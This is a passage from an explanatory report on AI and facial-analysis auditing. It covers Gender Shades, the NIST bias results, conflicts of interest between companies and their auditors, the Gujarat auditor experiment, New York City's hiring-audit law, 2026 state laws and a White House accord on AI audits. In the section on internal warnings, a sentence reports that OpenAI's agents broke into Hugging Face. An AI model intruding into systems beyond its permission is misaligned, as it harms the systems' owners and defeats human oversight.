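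Finally, Amazon cited its own test of the latest version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in how accurately the software labelled sex. Wood didn't break the results down by skin type, and an ethnic group can include both light and dark skin. Buolamwini objected that outsiders couldn't assess the claim without more information about the photographs. Amazon said it couldn't reproduce her results and that the researchers had not taken up its offers to collaborate.

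### From accuracy to police use

Later in 2019, a NIST study of 189 algorithms gave Amazon's critics stronger evidence about facial recognition. NIST tested whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, and they were often most common for African-American women. Similar groups were therefore at a disadvantage in both gender classification and facial recognition, as Bengio and the other signatories had feared.

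The NIST results are also a reason for caution about the 2018 improvements. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge in the 2023 version that a company can fix how its software labels sex without fixing how it matches faces. A police officer who relies on a false match may arrest the wrong person, which is a much more serious harm than a wrong label in a photo catalogue.

By then Buolamwini wanted more than better accuracy, and her testimony to the US Congress, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), called for a moratorium on police adoption of facial recognition until suitable regulation was in place. She also warned that a law covering only recognition would miss other uses of facial analysis. She cited, among other examples, a press investigation that found IBM had provided New York's police with tools to search video for people by skin tone and hair colour.

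In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the US had a federal law on the technology. *Gender Shades* had helped build support for restrictions, since civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had all cited it in letters. But the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial injustice, more than two years after the study appeared, and several cities had already restricted the technology, so the audit was at most partly responsible for the companies' decisions.

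These promises were also voluntary, and Amazon's guaranteed only one year. Some later product changes went further. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, reports that by 2023 IBM no longer made facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft had announced that it would retire the function that labels faces by sex. Microsoft had improved that function after the audit.

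### What the audit missed

*Gender Shades* measured one task on one set of photographs, and the retest ignored any face that a product failed to detect. A product that missed a dark-skinned face would therefore have scored better than one that found it but got the sex wrong. Buolamwini began this research after face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask, and she has called undetected faces a major problem for studies of facial analysis.

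The portraits were also unusually easy to classify. Members of parliament face the camera in steady light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on everyday pictures. The companies didn't have the benchmark when they updated their products, but the paper described it well enough to rebuild, as IBM did, so a company could have tuned its product to this sort of portrait. To check for this, Raji and Buolamwini suggest testing the products on a separate set of faces with a similar balance.

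Outsiders also couldn't see what the companies had changed. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of better training data, but Raji and Buolamwini could not tell how much of the improvement came from new photographs and how much from new algorithms. Collecting more faces can improve accuracy while doing harm that an audit of accuracy alone would miss. In response to the audit's findings, IBM assembled Diversity in Faces, the dataset whose figures the SMACTR paper later reversed. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people who had posted them had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

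Repeating the original test has since become harder. The Algorithmic Justice League stopped distributing the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark because European data-protection law now covers many of the portraits. It said it would publish the companies' original API responses instead, which would let other researchers check the 2018 calculations but not run the same faces through a new product.

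## Whether auditors are free to report what they find

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell helped write the SMACTR framework and jointly led Google's ethical AI team. Both left the company within about a year of the framework's publication, in disputes that began with another paper. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training data and produce fluent text that people may trust too much. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors.

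Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper, and wrote that if Google refused she would agree a date to leave. In December 2020 Google said it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, and had overlooked research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at equally short notice.

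Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, breaking its security rules and code of conduct. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

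In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues cite these departures as a sign of the conflict of interest in internal auditing, because the paper the two women co-wrote criticised a technology that later became important to Google's product plans. The example is imperfect because neither woman was auditing a Google product at the time, Google said it dismissed Mitchell over her handling of data, and the paper was still published, in March 2021. Still, Google could decide whether its employees' names appeared on criticism of its technology, and any company has the same power over its internal auditors.

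Managers can also ignore a warning. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing.

### Reporting to the board

Internal auditors don't have to answer to the managers whose product they examine. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should copy the arrangement common in large firms, where internal auditors report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

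Schuett uses a standard scheme called the Three Lines Model. The people who build and run a product manage its risks day to day, and specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board whether those groups are doing their jobs. The auditors can also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Unlike a SMACTR audit, which examines one product at a time, this kind of audit examines how the company manages risk in general.

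A manager who wants to launch a product would then find it harder to suppress a bad report. But Schuett accepts that senior managers may still capture the auditors, and that auditors can only report weaknesses they are skilled enough to recognise. A board is also a weaker check when one person dominates it, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. Reporting to the board also doesn't make the findings public, so Schuett's proposal might have helped someone at Google who had found a dangerous product, but it would not have given Gebru a right to publish.

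### When the company hires the auditor

A hired firm doesn't depend on the company for a salary, but the company can still decide what the firm examines and what the public hears. When ORCAA audited HireVue, it reviewed the documentation for only one of the company's assessments of job candidates. Raji and colleagues add that ORCAA did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity itself, and its announcement quoted ORCAA as finding that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias, without mentioning in that sentence how narrow the audit was.

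The pymetrics auditors had much better access because they could read the code. But they called their work a "cooperative audit" and let pymetrics help choose the questions. The questions covered whether the software met a fairness rule, but not whether the company's games could predict who would be good at a job. Raji and colleagues say this arrangement compromised the auditors' independence, and that the contract also limited what they could share.

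The auditors defended their approach in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021), where they wanted audits to be practical and constructive as well as independent, so that more companies would agree to them. They have a point, because no uninvited auditor could have read that code. But if a company accepts an audit only when it can help set the questions, the public learns little about the questions the company would have refused.

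Raji and colleagues argue from such cases that an external audit may work just like an internal one if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and faces few consequences afterwards. They compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes. All of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, and those that let the audited company choose and pay an outside auditor also required the auditor to be accredited, meaning approved by a recognised body. Neither safeguard was in general use in AI auditing.

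Research on other industries supports the concern about payment. Car owners tend not to go back to emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, which gives the stations a reason to be lenient. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Financial auditors produced worse audits when a client seemed willing to buy other services from them later. The evidence is less clear on whether companies should have to change auditors regularly, since a new auditor may be less friendly with the client but also knows less about it.

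A common argument is that auditors will report honestly to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) makes this argument with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. Raji and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same case. Andersen sold Enron both audits and consulting, and feared losing a very lucrative client. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion despite the risk to Andersen's reputation.

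### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. Many factories there already had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for some factories, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

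Researchers left about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between factories), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

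Raji and colleagues describe this as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool. But the experiment also changed who chose the auditors and who checked their work, so comparing the two groups of factories can't show how much of the improvement came from pay. An auditor who expects someone to repeat a measurement has a good reason to report it honestly, even if the factory is paying.

The repeat measurements are the easiest part of the experiment to copy, but AI auditors would also find them harder to carry out. Two engineers can sample the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. For AI there is often no agreed limit, and it "remains notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit. The experiment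 is good evidence that a company's control over its auditor can corrupt an audit, but weaker evidence about which single reform would prevent this in AI.

### Threats against uninvited auditors

Adversarial auditors have no client to please, but the companies they study can threaten them. Raji and colleagues list several cases. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform with data that volunteers had collected. The German group AlgorithmWatch said Facebook had threatened it with legal action over a similar study of Instagram. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

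Facebook said that the New York project collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch ended its project, but Facebook denied having threatened to sue. Collecting social media data for audits does raise privacy concerns, but a company can also use them to justify stopping research it dislikes.

Researchers in the United States also used to fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, for breaking a website's terms of service. A federal court ruled in 2020 that doing so for research was not a crime under the Act, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive for a university group or a small charity to defend against.

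Raji and colleagues propose that an oversight board vet outside auditors and give them a form of access that would avoid some of these conflicts. The access would work much as it does in NIST's facial recognition tests, for which companies provide their models through a special interface, so NIST can test a model without taking possession of it. Raji and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who follow professional standards, and they want auditors who misuse the data to lose their accreditation.

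### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 dealt with secrecy by making employers publish the results of audits of their hiring tools. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer must post these ratios, but the law sets no minimum. City rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller, but the employer or seller still chooses and pays the auditor.

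For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers also had a reason to interpret the law narrowly, since a poor ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant to sue.

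Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about such software in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

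### The state laws of 2026

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, cites New York's law as an example of a rule too narrow to change much. By then several states had passed laws on auditing "frontier" developers, which build the most capable models. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these laws, describes measures in three states.

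Illinois is the only one of the three that requires audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, makes frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it annually. The plan gives auditors something definite to check, although each developer writes its own.

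California started with rules for auditors. SB 813 instructs a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", several states' term for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone who is not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 is more tentative, asking a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

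A register or licence lets a state exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, as accreditation does in other industries, but it doesn't alone stop a company from looking for the most lenient auditor on the list. Raji and colleagues so support accreditation but would also have a regulator choose the auditors, or pay them from a central fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a new body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Of the 2026 proposals, this is the closest to what the researchers tried in Gujarat.

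### The White House accord

The federal government has left auditing to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports, which is close to what Schuett recommended.

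Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg described it as "a start". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI has "very real risks" and that ways to address them were "still under discussion". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among the experts who doubted that companies should police themselves.

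In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their task is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of the controls, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the job as "to monitor model safety", which could be much larger.

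The accord also doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Avani Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. A company could meet every December deadline with an auditor it chose itself, a narrow assignment and no published findings.

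In September the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and others replied in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they write, and to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They also said that no AI company should own an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings. METR's investigation at OpenAI would have met only some of these conditions, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

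Even under such conditions, an evaluator may hope for a job or another invitation. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of the forum's detailed independence standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers from the company under evaluation, and that none of its rules can remove the fear of losing access next time. A fixed fee doesn't solve that problem either, because companies still decide whom to let in and can refuse an evaluator whose last report was critical.

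AI companies tend to present outside assessment as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, says outsiders can check whether a company's safety conclusions hold up under different methods, or provide expertise and staff the company lacks. Both are useful, but an outsider who helps with a company's testing is not well placed to judge that testing.

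CDT (2025) advised matching an auditor's independence to the purpose of the audit, and wanted auditors to disclose their methods, assumptions and which version of a system they examined. In its September 2026 article, CDT warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Clearview AI has already used an audit method in this way, advertising its software as "100% accurate" for all demographic groups under a method borrowed from the American Civil Liberties Union while facing legal action over how it had collected photographs of faces.
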